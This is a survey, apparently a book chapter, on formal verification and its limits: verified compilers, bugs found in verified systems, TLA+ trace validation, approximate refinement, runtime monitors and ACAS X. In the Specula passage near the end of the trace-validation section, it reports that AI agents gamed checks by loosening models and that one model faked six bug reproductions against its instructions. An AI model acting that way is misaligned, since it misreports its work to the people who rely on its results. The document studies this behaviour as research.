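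The work on memory copies came from Framatome, which builds safety systems for nuclear power stations. Berard and Kreckel (2026) explain in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* that control engineers draw a diagram, a program translates it into C, and CompCert compiles the C. The generated C copies many small structures, and the code CompCert produced for these copies was slow. Changing the unproved expansion might have sped up the copying, but it would also have put more complicated code into the trusted computing base.

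Framatome and its academic partners instead proved a new expansion correct. It breaks each copy into pieces that single load and store instructions can handle. Unproved code can also merge neighbouring copies, and a proved checker examines the result. The compiler is easier to trust because only a simple rule for each size of piece remains unproved. On 82 controllers, the code that copies input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average, and 1.9 times as fast once the engineers had also reordered the variables.

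Valex, a commercial tool, checks each executable separately. Because it starts from CompCert's internal assembly code, it could also catch a misprinted instruction. It can't check whether CompCert's model gives that instruction the right meaning, so it would not have revealed the KVX error.

CakeML produces machine code directly, so it doesn't need an external assembler. Its compiler had a bug on MIPS-64 like CompCert's on PowerPC, in which an offset was too large for its field. Projects that build on CakeML inherit its remaining assumptions. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), for instance, describes a device-driver language whose compiler reuses CakeML's passes. The paper lists the theorem prover, an unverified linker and the match between Arm's specification and its processors as things people still have to trust.

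Regulators have begun to give certification credit for CompCert's correctness proof. CompCert's qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft was announced in March 2026. It was the first time a manufacturer could count the use of a compiler towards the certification of critical avionics software.

### Whether a verified replacement is safer

Replacing an unproved component of the trusted computing base may introduce new errors, because the replacement needs a model of whatever the old component dealt with. Monniaux and Boulmé make this point about plans to replace extraction with direct code generation. Many people use the OCaml compiler and its libraries, so somebody would probably notice if the compiler called a library function wrongly. A new code generator for a few verified programs has far fewer users. Its developers also have to model processor instructions and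 the conventions for calling other code, which is where many of CompCert's errors were.

Integer division shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Some processors have no instruction for it, so a compiler has to use software. If CompCert calls an established library, its correctness proof depends on the assumption that the library is right. Its developers could instead build the division steps into CompCert, but they would then have to prove them correct. Monniaux and Boulmé suspect that the established library would still be more thoroughly tested than the built-in version.

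A mismatch between two formal models is another risk. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, gave this as a reason for checking GCC's output by translation validation instead of using CompCert. The proofs about seL4's C code and about CompCert use different logics, and Heiser's team couldn't be certain that C has the same semantics in both.

However, Csmith found 281 bugs in GCC and LLVM despite their wide use, many of them in optimisations that millions of programs had passed through. Optimisations suit proof because it is fairly clear what they should preserve, even though they are intricate. The objection is stronger for calling conventions and instruction encodings, which are less intricate but hard to describe completely. For these, an old component may be the better choice until someone has tested the new model against real machines.

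Monniaux and Boulmé give such testing the highest priority. Researchers have tested a detailed public model of ARM's instruction set against ARM's own test suite, but CompCert can't use that model directly because CompCert's own model is more abstract. For example, CompCert represents a pointer as a block of memory and a position within it, while the processor stores it as a single number.

### Compilers and bug reports from AI agents

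AI agents can now write compilers, prove them correct and look for bugs in them. Regehr used YARPGen, another generator of random programs, to test an unverified C compiler written by Claude. YARPGen can predict what each program should print, so the test doesn't need a second compiler for comparison. Claude's compiler mistranslated many of the programs.

For the compiler described in *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) had Claude Code write the proofs as well, and didn't read the verified code. Axon compiles a small language inspired by Fortran for ARM processors. The work took 34 days, and about 31,000 of the 38,000 lines are theorems and their proofs. Unlike CompCert's theorem, Axon's also guarantees that compilation succeeds for every well-formed program, so a compiler that rejected everything would not satisfy it.

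The proofs exposed rare mistakes, such as a missing case for copying a floating-point variable from memory to a register. They could easily have missed another bug, in which Axon stored program values in register x18, which macOS on ARM reserves for its own use. Axon's model describes only the hardware, where x18 is an ordinary register, so it had no obvious place for the operating system's rule. A test program revealed the bug by giving a different result from a reference version. Axon now has a separate check that forbids the register.

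Axon's model is also slightly wrong about fused multiply-add. A real processor rounds only once, after the addition, but the model also rounds after the multiplication. For example, with two significant digits, the model rounds 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 to 1.2, so subtracting 1.2 gives 0. The processor subtracts 1.2 from 1.21 and gives 0.01. Axon's definition of the source language makes the same simplification, so the two agree and the proof succeeds. Rinard acknowledges the discrepancy. A program that depends on the last digit could still behave differently from what the theorem implies.

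Rinard only skimmed the unproved parts, which include a parser of about 650 lines, a printer of about 580 lines and a processor model of about 500 lines. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes how to check the printer and the processor model. A program starts the model and a real processor in the same state, runs the same instructions on both and compares the final states. Monniaux and Boulmé wanted this kind of test for CompCert. It is easier for Axon because the model contains only the instructions that the compiler can produce.

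Agents are also quickly finding bugs in unverified compilers. In SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, agents examining LLVM's code for x86 processors reported almost two bugs a minute. The author had checked only about a fifth of the reports. Some reports were wrong, but at least one described a very serious error.

Compiler bugs can undermine proofs about compiled programs. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) lets someone prove that they ran a particular machine-code program correctly. If the compiler mistranslated the source, the proof is still valid but concerns the wrong program. To study this risk, *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) gave agents one known LLVM bug at a time and up to four hours to write a valid Rust program that triggered it. The study kept only the cases in which running the compiled program confirmed the error.

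Projects that share a processor model can share its mistakes. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program is running. The processor may still hold old instructions in its cache, so the compiler has to clear the cache before it runs new ones. The proof therefore depends on the model describing the cache's behavior correctly. *SafeJIT* reuses the RISC-V model configuration from the xv6 kernel proof, along with a modified version of the tool that translates the model into Lean. Kaashoek and Zeldovich had found a bug in that tool as well as the one in the RISC-V model.

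## Bugs found in other verified systems

Almost all the bugs that researchers found in CompCert were outside its proved passes. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that each run on several computers. They spent more than eight months reviewing the code, writing tests and simulating network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs, none in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

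| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim, the unverified code between the proved program and the operating system | 11 | A server crashes after receiving part of a request |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | The specification lets a request take effect twice |

### The three systems

Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service keeps running if some of them crash. IronFleet uses the MultiPaxos protocol, and Verdi uses Raft. Both protocols make the servers agree on a single order for all requests, so clients seem to be dealing with one server. Chapar guarantees only *causal consistency*, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. For example, anyone who can read a reply can also read the message it answers.

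IronFleet's proof is a refinement in two stages. The program each server runs refines a model of the protocol, in which several servers exchange messages. That model refines the most abstract one, a single machine that carries out one request at a time. One request may take many messages, but only one of the protocol's steps matches a step of the single machine, and the others are stuttering steps.

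The proved programs all access the network and disk through a shim, whose behaviour the proofs assume. The bugs occurred in shims, specifications and auxiliary tools, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code.

### A duplicated packet and a partial request

Chapar's servers sent each other updates using UDP, a network protocol that can lose, reorder or duplicate packets. The algorithm they followed assumes a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues broke causal consistency as follows:

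1. Client A sets *key* to "NA" and then to "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and sets *key-effect* to "Reply".
3. The network delivers A's first update a second time.
4. Client C reads "Reply" from *key-effect*, but then reads "NA" from *key*.

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it. Before applying an update, a server checks that it has already applied everything the update depends on. A's first update still passes this check when it arrives again, so the server reapplies it and overwrites "Request".

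Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as it does in their model. That is true, but the model left out duplicated packets, which can occur on the network their shim used. The model was therefore not a sound abstraction of the system they had built.

Verdi's clients sent requests over TCP, which delivers data reliably and in order, but not always in one piece. A 100-byte request might arrive as 60 bytes followed by 40. Verdi's server read from the connection once and treated the result as the whole request, so it crashed when it tried to decode an incomplete one. The fix is to keep reading until the whole request has arrived.

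Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi's and Chapar's proofs covered only safety, so they would not have ruled out a server that stopped responding, even with a perfect shim. Other bugs did more damage. For example, Verdi periodically saved a snapshot of its data but erased the old one before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data.

One of the 11 bugs is hard to classify. When a recovering Verdi server was more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory while listing the missing entries. The function that failed came from proved code, but Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim bug because the memory limit belongs to the runtime, the software that supports a program while it runs. The proof didn't cover the function's memory use.

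### Errors in specifications and tools

IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect only once. A client that gets no answer may repeat a request, and if the request is "add 10 to the balance", carrying it out twice gives the wrong total. IronFleet's code discarded duplicates, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification.

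The developers didn't consider this a bug because, in their view, linearizability doesn't include a guarantee against repeated requests, and the application can discard duplicates itself. They added a comment to make the omission clear. Either way, an auditor could easily have missed the omission, and Fonseca and colleagues say they didn't notice it at first either.

The other specification bug was in an example client for Chapar that uploads a photo and then a post. The client was supposed to check that anyone who could see the post could also see the photo. Instead, it checked that the post wasn't empty, which was always true at that point in the program.

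The most serious tool bug was in IronFleet's build program, which checked the verifier's summary for errors but ignored a later message that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it accepted any program, including one that asserted "false". Fonseca and colleagues discovered this because of a second bug: the prover supplied with IronFleet failed to start because its package mixed 32-bit and 64-bit files. A third bug made the verifier report success if a user interrupted it. None of the three was in the part of the tools that checks proofs.

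### What testing caught

Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit, PK, to find these kinds of bugs. It duplicates and reorders packets, interrupts disk writes and returns false error messages. It also tests whether the verifier rejects incorrect programs, and removes parts of a correct program to check whether the altered program still meets the specification.

PK detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It misses the stack overflow, the interrupted verifier and the useless check in Chapar's client. But its developers designed it after studying these bugs, so we can't infer from this result what share of unknown bugs it would find in another system.

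The study covered only three prototypes and concentrated on their source code and specifications, so it may have missed errors in other parts of the trusted computing base, such as the operating system. Still, the lack of protocol bugs is impressive. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs in one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, with at least one in each system. Those systems had more features and many more users, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Of the three prototypes, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components and was the only one with no shim bugs.

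### A verified compression library

A more recent case involves lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib. As de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, explains, AI wrote the library in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and proved it correct with little human guidance. The main theorem says that for any data d smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level k,

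decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

De Moura, Lean's chief architect, attributes the size limit to the way the AI constructed the proof.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of a library verified in Lean. A Claude agent was given the code without its theorems and documentation and asked to attack it. The agent used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the library 105,823,818 times. They found no memory errors in the library's own code, but they exposed two other bugs.

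One bug was a *heap overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has reserved. To store n bytes, Lean's runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, using 64-bit arithmetic that wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved 23 bytes but would read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them. A malicious 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

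The other bug was in lean-zip's archive reader, which opens ZIP files. The reader didn't check the size listed in the file for its contents, so if a tiny file listed a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), the reader tried to allocate that much memory and crashed. Ordinary unzip programs first compare the listed size with the actual file.

The heap overflow came from a bug in the Lean runtime, which every proof about a Lean program assumes is correct. The crash came from the archive reader, about which nobody had stated or proved any theorem. A proof that the reader never requests more data than the file contains would have prevented the crash. It would also have stopped this ZIP file from triggering the overflow, because the file reached the runtime through the same unchecked size. But the runtime would still have been faulty, and a five-line Lean program is enough to show the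 error.

The 105.8 million runs are good evidence about memory safety but weaker evidence about the theorem. Lean's type system prevents many memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem, and Claude credited the type system when assessing the code. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, while an attacker can send any file. Its equation would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The developers relied on zlib's existing tests to check that lean-zip behaves like zlib.

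In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug in its kernel, the program that checks every proof. A malicious program could use the bug to get any statement accepted, even a false one. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited this bug and also passed a week-old version of an independent checker because of an unrelated bug in that checker.

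### Checking logs against a model

Many teams write and check a TLA+ model of a protocol, then write the program separately in a language such as C++ or Java, and never prove anything about the code. A refinement proof between the model and the program would often take too much work. *Trace validation* is an easier way to compare them. Developers make the program log what it does, run it, and use a model checker to find out whether the model allows the logged behavior.

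Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, define the check precisely. Let S be the set of finite behaviours that the model allows, and T the set of behaviours consistent with the log. The log passes if

S ∩ T ≠ ∅.

T usually has many members because a log may omit some variables, and an omitted variable could have had any value. Requiring T ⊆ S would be too strict, since most of those values would be impossible in the model. Unlike a refinement proof, trace validation checks only whether one recorded run is consistent with the model.

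One example is a database transaction that several computers must all be ready to commit. The model keeps a set of the computers that have reported "prepared", and the manager commits when the set contains them all. A programmer might count the "prepared" messages instead. Suppose the computers are A and B. A reports "prepared", gets no answer in time and sends the message again. The count reaches two, so the manager commits, although B isn't ready. In the model, the set still contains only A, so no behaviour the model permits matches the program's log.

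Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches in every program they tried, but some were harmless. One model needlessly forbade a computer to send messages to itself. In other cases, the program combined two of the model's steps into one. A faulty run can also pass the check if the log leaves out too much. In the extreme case, a log that records only the number of steps would match any model that can run for that many steps.

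### The Confidential Consortium Framework

The Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is a Microsoft platform for cloud services that must be trustworthy even if the people running the servers are not. Its servers use a modified version of Raft to agree on a shared log of transactions. One server, the leader, sends new entries to the others, called followers. An entry is committed once enough servers have it, and no server may remove it after that.

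*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) describes six serious bugs in the framework's protocol that its engineers found and fixed before any of them affected users.

| Bug | How the engineers found it |
|---|---|
| Votes counted wrongly while the group of servers is changing | 48 hours of exhaustive model checking |
| Leader commits entries from an earlier leader too soon | Comparing the code with the model; simulation later showed that the first fix was wrong |
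| Leader commits entries after a follower rejects a message | Trace validation, then simulation |
| Follower deletes committed entries | Trace validation |
| Follower confirms entries that may not match the leader's | Trace validation work on the previous bug |
| Server retires too early, which can halt the whole network | Simulation, after engineers made the model and tests more realistic |

The engineers found the third bug by combining trace validation with simulation, which explores random behaviours of the model. The leader records how much of each follower's log is known to match its own. Trace validation revealed that when a follower rejected a message, this number could fall in the code but stayed the same in the model. The engineers changed one line of the model to match the code, and simulation then found a 34-state behaviour that violated a main safety property. They turned this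 behaviour into a test, which confirmed that the real program had the bug.

The first bug shows why the engineers also needed to check the model by itself. Suppose the group is changing from servers A, B and C to C, D and E. CCF counted the votes of both groups together, so C could become leader with three of the five votes, from C, D and E. But if A hadn't yet received the change, it could become leader with two of the old group's three votes, from A and B. The group would then have two leaders in the same term, which Raft forbids. CCF's operators had added and removed only one server at a time, so the bug had never caused harm.

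CCF's tests had already triggered the fourth bug, but their checks were too weak to detect it. Trace validation compares every recorded step with the model, so it doesn't depend on programmers putting the right check in the right place.

Adding the logging took about a day, but the team needed another two engineer-months before most logs passed validation, partly because they had to add features to the model checker. Trace validation is now one of CCF's routine automated tests, though it can still miss a bug that no test triggers.

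### Newer tools

Logs are harder to check when several threads share memory on one computer, because their operations overlap. *OmniLink* (Hackett, Wrench and colleagues, 2026) records when each operation starts and ends, then searches for an order that fits both these times and the model. Reading the clock can hide a bug, because it stops the processor from reordering memory accesses across that point. OmniLink can therefore time a burst of operations as a single unit. It found a previously unknown bug in a published data structure, the Balanced Augmented Tree, whose designers confirmed it.

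Logs from live services also provide evidence. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) uses the audit logs of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Its method requires complete logs, unlike that of Cirstea and colleagues.

Writing a model of a large program used to take experts months. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI agents to write the TLA+ model, choose the properties that must always hold, add logging to the program, and repair the model when it doesn't match a log. It found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, 207 of them new, at a median cost of $57 per system. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of them, and developers had confirmed 68 by the time of publication. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler since 2021.

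The agents tended to cheat by making the model so permissive that the logs passed. In one version of Raft, an agent let followers overwrite the end of their log whenever a message arrived. The logs then fitted the model, but a delayed message could delete committed entries. Trace validation can reveal that a model allows too little but not that it allows too much, so Specula also checks each repaired model against the protocol's safety properties, which exposed this mistake.

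A violation in the model may still not be a bug in the real program, so Specula tries to reproduce each one there before reporting it. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs, and the agents dismissed 48.8% after finding evidence against them. This step also depends on the agents reporting honestly. When Cheng and colleagues used a weaker language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, it faked six reproductions by putting the program directly into an illegal state, although its instructions forbade this. They saw no such cases with Claude Opus 4.8.

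## Approximate refinement for physical systems

Every refinement relation described so far requires the two models to look identical to an observer. That suits the railway, where a train is either in the section or not, but two models of a moving object almost never agree exactly on its position or speed. If a model without friction puts a robot at 5.00 m and a more detailed one puts it at 5.02 m, exact simulation fails, even if a two-centimetre difference doesn't matter.

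Adding variables for the errors can keep the relation exact, but Girard and Pappas (2007) point out in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* that this limits how much simpler the abstract model can be. They instead let the models differ by a stated amount.

### Matching within a distance

Let d measure the distance between two observations, such as two positions in metres. A relation ~ between concrete and abstract states is an *approximate simulation* with precision ε if, whenever s ~ u:

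- the observations of s and u are at most ε apart, and
- if C has a step from s to s′, A has a step with the same label from u to some u′ with s′ ~ u′.

Each starting state of C also needs a matching starting state of A. A label may be the input the system receives or, for continuous motion, the time that passes during the step. Setting ε to zero gives exact simulation again.

The same induction as before shows that every run of C has a run of A that stays within ε of it. If the abstract robot never comes within ε of a forbidden area, the concrete robot never enters that area. The abstract model becomes a sound abstraction for this purpose if we expand its set of reachable positions by ε in every direction, though it may not be one otherwise.

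An auditor now has to read ε and d as well as the abstract model. With a large enough ε, a relation can match models that have little in common, and if d compares only positions, the proof gives no information about speed.

### Simulation functions

Suppose a planner models a robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded. In the concrete model the wheels slip, which adds an error of up to 0.1 m at each step. The robot could be a metre from its planned position after ten steps and ten metres after a hundred, so no fixed ε would bound the error over arbitrarily long runs.

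Now let the robot correct half of its current error at each step. If e is its distance from the plan, measured along the track, and w is the slip, then

e′ = 0.5e + w, with |w| ≤ 0.1.

If e is at most 0.2 m, the next error is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 m. So if the robot starts within 0.2 m of the plan, it stays within 0.2 m forever.

A *simulation function* V generalises this argument. It assigns a number to each pair of states and must satisfy

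V(s, u) ≥ d(s, u), and for every step s → s′ there is a step u → u′ with V(s′, u′) ≤ V(s, u).

V is at least as large as the visible error, and the abstract model can always move so that V doesn't grow. The pairs with V ≤ ε therefore form an approximate simulation with precision ε. For the robot, V can be the larger of |e| and 0.2. Engineers use similar functions, called Lyapunov functions, to prove that a system is stable.

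Girard and Pappas tested a two-way version of the method on a system with 100 variables. Their first abstract model had six variables, and its error was too large for them to show that the system avoided an unsafe region. A ten-variable model was accurate enough. The whole check took about 4 seconds, compared with 51 seconds for computing the states the original system could reach. As in counterexample-guided refinement, adding detail removed a false alarm. They add that the further a system stays from the unsafe region, the simpler its abstract model can be.

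### Errors add up

Each approximate refinement in a chain adds its own error, whereas exact refinements can be chained any number of times without loss. If C stays within ε₁ of B, and B stays within ε₂ of A, then C is only guaranteed to stay within ε₁ + ε₂ of A. The same bound holds for the distances between timed systems in *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems (Full Version)* (2012).

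Suppose a third model of the robot includes the motors' response and stays within 0.3 m of the model with slipping wheels. The third model then stays within 0.5 m of the plan. If the robot must keep at least 1.0 m from the shelves, someone has to prove that the plan keeps at least 1.5 m from them. Proving 1.2 m for the plan would guarantee only 0.7 m in the third model.

This margin requires wider aisles and more space between robots. If we treat the robot as a point, it needs an aisle 2 m wide to keep its distance from the shelves on both sides, but the proof requires 3 m. To guarantee a gap of 1.0 m between two such robots, their plans must stay 2.0 m apart, because each robot may be half a metre off its plan.

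In probabilistic models, errors can also build up with every step. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) surveys ways to measure the distance between such models. Suppose the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.0001 at each step. Over 10,000 steps, which take just under 17 minutes at ten steps a second, adding these errors gives a bound of 1 on the difference between the models' collision probabilities. That bound is useless because no two probabilities can differ by more than 1.

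Multiplying the chances of agreement at each step gives a slightly better bound, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. So even if the abstract model had a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the concrete model's chance could still be about 63% under this bound. For the errors to add up to at most one in a million, the error per step would have to be at most 0.0000000001. The real difference may be much smaller than the bound, but proving this requires showing that later steps cancel earlier errors, as the robot's corrections do.

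### Planning with the simple model

*Hierarchical control* uses a simple, abstract model to run a complex system as well as to verify it. In *Hierarchical Control using Approximate Simulation Relations* (Girard and Pappas, 2006), designers build a controller for the abstract model, and an *interface* translates its commands into commands for the complex system. The simulation function determines the interface and bounds the error.

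The robot's correction rule is an interface of this kind. If the plan is to move u metres in the next step, and the robot is at p instead of the planned position a, the interface commands a move of

u + 0.5(a − p).

The planner searches for a path through the simple model and keeps the extra margin from obstacles, so it doesn't need to model wheel slip.

The interface must be able to follow every plan, which limits the length of each planned step. When the error is 0.2 m, the correction is 0.1 m, so if the motors can move the robot at most 1.0 m per step, a planned step can be at most 0.9 m. Otherwise the robot could fall behind without being able to catch up, and the 0.2 m bound would fail.

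### Differential refinement logic

People can also put the uncertainty into the abstract model and prove an exact refinement, instead of bounding an error numerically. *Differential refinement logic* does this for *hybrid systems*, which combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. It describes a system as a program that may contain differential equations. Loos and Platzer's *Differential Refinement Logic* defines the formula α ≤ β to mean that β can reach every state that α can reach from the current state. As with inclusion of behaviours, any safety property proved for β then holds for α.

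The relation compares which states programs reach, not when they reach them. For example, a program in which x grows at rate 2 for any length of time is equivalent to one in which x grows at rate 9, since both can reach every value above the starting one. If a clock variable records the time, the two programs are no longer equivalent.

Loos and Platzer use the logic to connect two ways of modelling a controller. In an *event-triggered* model, a car brakes at the moment it has just enough room to stop before a stop sign. This model is relatively easy to prove safe, but no sensor can measure the distance continuously. In a *time-triggered* model, the controller checks the distance at least once every T seconds. Engineers can build such a controller, but it is harder to verify.

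At speed v with braking deceleration B, the car needs v²/2B to stop. At 20 m/s and 5 m/s², that is 40 m. If the controller checks every half second and the car keeps its speed in between, it may travel another 10 m before the next check. It must therefore brake if a check shows less than 50 m left. This rule is stricter than the event-triggered one, so the event-triggered car could also do everything the time-triggered car does, and the safety proof applies to both.

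Loos and Platzer proved most of this refinement once for a general template, leaving three statements to prove for each new system. These statements involve only arithmetic on real numbers, with no differential equations, so an algorithm can in principle decide them. One is that a choice that is safe for the next T seconds is also safe in the event-triggered model. Another is that braking keeps the car on the safe side of the trigger. A fixed trigger such as "10 feet before the sign" fails this condition because a fast car needs more room to stop.

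Later work makes such proofs easier to maintain and to trust. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer) carries a safety proof from one version of a design to the next by proving a refinement for the change. *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic* (Prebet and Platzer, 2024) gives the logic a form that needs only a small prover core.

### Monitoring the real system

All these relations connect one model to another, so measurements are needed to check whether the real robot or car fits the lowest-level model. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) turns a proved model into a *monitor*, a program that checks whether the system's behaviour so far is possible in the model. If it isn't, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor starts a fallback action such as braking.

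Their example is a water tank that must not overflow. It holds m litres, its pipes can add or remove up to one litre a second, and the controller adjusts the flow at least every T seconds. If the level is x, the proved model allows a flow f only if

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/T.

In a 10-litre tank holding 9.5 litres, with T equal to one second, the controller may add at most 0.5 litres a second. Suppose it chooses 0.3. The monitor checks this choice before the valves move, so it can stop a bad command from an unverified controller. A second later, the monitor checks the level, which should be 9.8 litres. If the level is 9.95, something missing from the model, such as a leaking inlet, is adding water, and the monitor starts the fallback.

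A real sensor almost never reads exactly 9.8, so the model needs a tolerance. If the true flow may differ from the chosen flow by 0.1 litres a second, the monitor should accept any level from 9.7 to 9.9. But the controller must then add no more than 0.4 litres a second, and someone has to prove the new model safe.

ModelPlex uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to derive the monitor's conditions by proof, so nobody has to trust a programmer to choose the right checks. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a related project that produces verified controller programs and uses a verified checker for the proofs.

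A monitor resembles trace validation, but it runs while there may still be time to act. It can detect an unexpected motion only after the motion has begun. If a burst pipe added ten litres between two measurements, the tank would overflow before any fallback started. The safety guarantee therefore assumes a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Mitsch and Platzer say that without such a limit, the monitor still detects departures when it takes a measurement, but the fallback is only a best effort. The monitor also depends on its sensors, and will detect nothing wrong if the level gauge sticks at 9.8.

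### Conformance testing

*Conformance testing* compares a system with its model before the system goes into service. Testers give both the same inputs and check whether the outputs satisfy a chosen relation:

| Relation | What each test must show |
|---|---|
| Input-output conformance | After any exchange the model allows, the system's next output, or its silence, is one the model allows |
| Trace conformance | Some single run of the model stays within ε of the whole measured run |
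| Conformance in time and space | Each point of one run has a point of the other within τ seconds and distance ε |
| Reachable-set conformance | Each measured output is one the model could produce at that time |

The tolerance in time matters when a system changes suddenly. If a ball hits the floor at 5 m/s and bounces back at nearly the same speed, its velocity changes by almost 10 m/s in an instant. A model that predicts the bounce a hundredth of a second late is wrong about the velocity by almost 10 m/s during that time, even if it is accurate otherwise.

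Reachable-set conformance is weaker than trace conformance because different runs of the model may account for different measurements. It is enough for a claim such as "the robot never enters this area", but not for one about the order of events. If the robot always stays on the left in some runs of the model and always stays on the right in the others, a real robot that switches sides would still pass the reachable-set test.

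A single failed test shows that the system does not conform, assuming the measurements are right. Passed tests cannot prove that it conforms, but they can support a statistical claim if the runs are independent and typical of real use. After 300 such runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs would fail.

Testers can also choose ε from measurements, for instance by taking the largest error in n runs. The chance that the next run has a larger error is then at most 1/(n + 1), or 1% for 99 runs. This is a much weaker guarantee than a refinement proof that the error never exceeds ε, and the 1/(n + 1) bound no longer holds if the floor gets wet or the tyres wear down.

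### ACAS X

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to prevent collisions between aircraft. The system tells a pilot to climb, to descend, not to climb or not to descend. Its advice comes mainly from a huge table of scores, which a computer optimised to make near collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots too often. In a near collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

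ACAS X's table of advice was too large to verify directly. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) instead built a simple model that may give any advice satisfying a safety condition, and proved that this model prevents near collisions. They then checked whether the table's advice satisfied the condition. In Event-B terms, this is guard strengthening, since the real system may give advice only when the abstract model could have given it.

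The condition is derived from the weakest response that still complies with the advice. Suppose an aircraft in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, and the pilot reacts at once, accelerating upward at a quarter of gravity, the minimum allowed in the model. The aircraft reaches the required rate after about 3 seconds and has climbed 100 feet after about 5.6 seconds. If the other aircraft is flying level at the original height, the advice is safe as long as the two aircraft take longer than about 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Pilots may climb faster, which only increases the separation.

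Jeannin and colleagues checked all 648,591,384,375 points in version 13 of the table, except for one advisory for encounters with several aircraft. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the condition and some other advice would have passed. This happened at 2.4% of points if pilots reacted immediately and 2.3% if they took three seconds. Some of the remaining points were still unsafe because no available advice passed.

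In one counterexample, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet a second. The aircraft with ACAS X is 1,200 feet lower and climbing at 3,000 feet a minute, while the other is descending at the same rate. Without any advice, they would pass about 1,000 feet apart vertically. The table's advice is "do not climb". The lower aircraft levels off after climbing about 155 feet, and the other descends to within 67 feet of its height as they meet. The main cause was a poor estimate in the table of when the aircraft would meet, and the developers began improving that estimate.

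Most of the disagreements were less serious. They arose because the simple model assumed that pilots would follow one advisory forever, but ACAS X can correct its advisory later and often waits before giving a disruptive one. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) added a second advisory to the model and repeated the comparison under 16 assumptions about pilots' delays and accelerations.

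| Advice in the abstract model | Counterexamples |
|---|---|
| One advisory, followed forever | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| One advisory, then a correction | 32 to 899 million |

The first row covers only the 196 billion points at which no advisory was already in force, so the rate there was about 8%. The extra detail removed at least 94% of the counterexamples. Some of the rest may also be false alarms, because the condition is stricter than necessary in some situations. The developers received test encounters based on these counterexamples.

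Even if the comparison had found no counterexamples in the table, it would not have completed the refinement proof. ACAS X interpolates the scores between the table's points, so the advice it selects in the middle of a cell may differ from the advice at every corner. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call their comparison a thorough test and not a verification. The comparison also left out adjustments that ACAS X makes during flight, for example near the ground, and assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds.

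The proof assumed that the other aircraft flies in a straight line. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced this assumption with a game in which the other pilot may manoeuvre, even unhelpfully. They proved conditions under which the pilot with ACAS X can always avoid a near collision. Their proof needs a limit on the other aircraft's acceleration, since nobody can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

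Jeannin and colleagues proposed three ways of using the safety condition in ACAS X itself. The developers could penalise unsafe advice when they compute the table, or lower its score during flight. They could also add a monitor like ModelPlex, which would check each piece of advice just before the pilot receives it and replace it if necessary. The monitor would cover interpolated advice too, because it would check only the aircraft's current situation.

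## Abstract models in guarantees for AI systems

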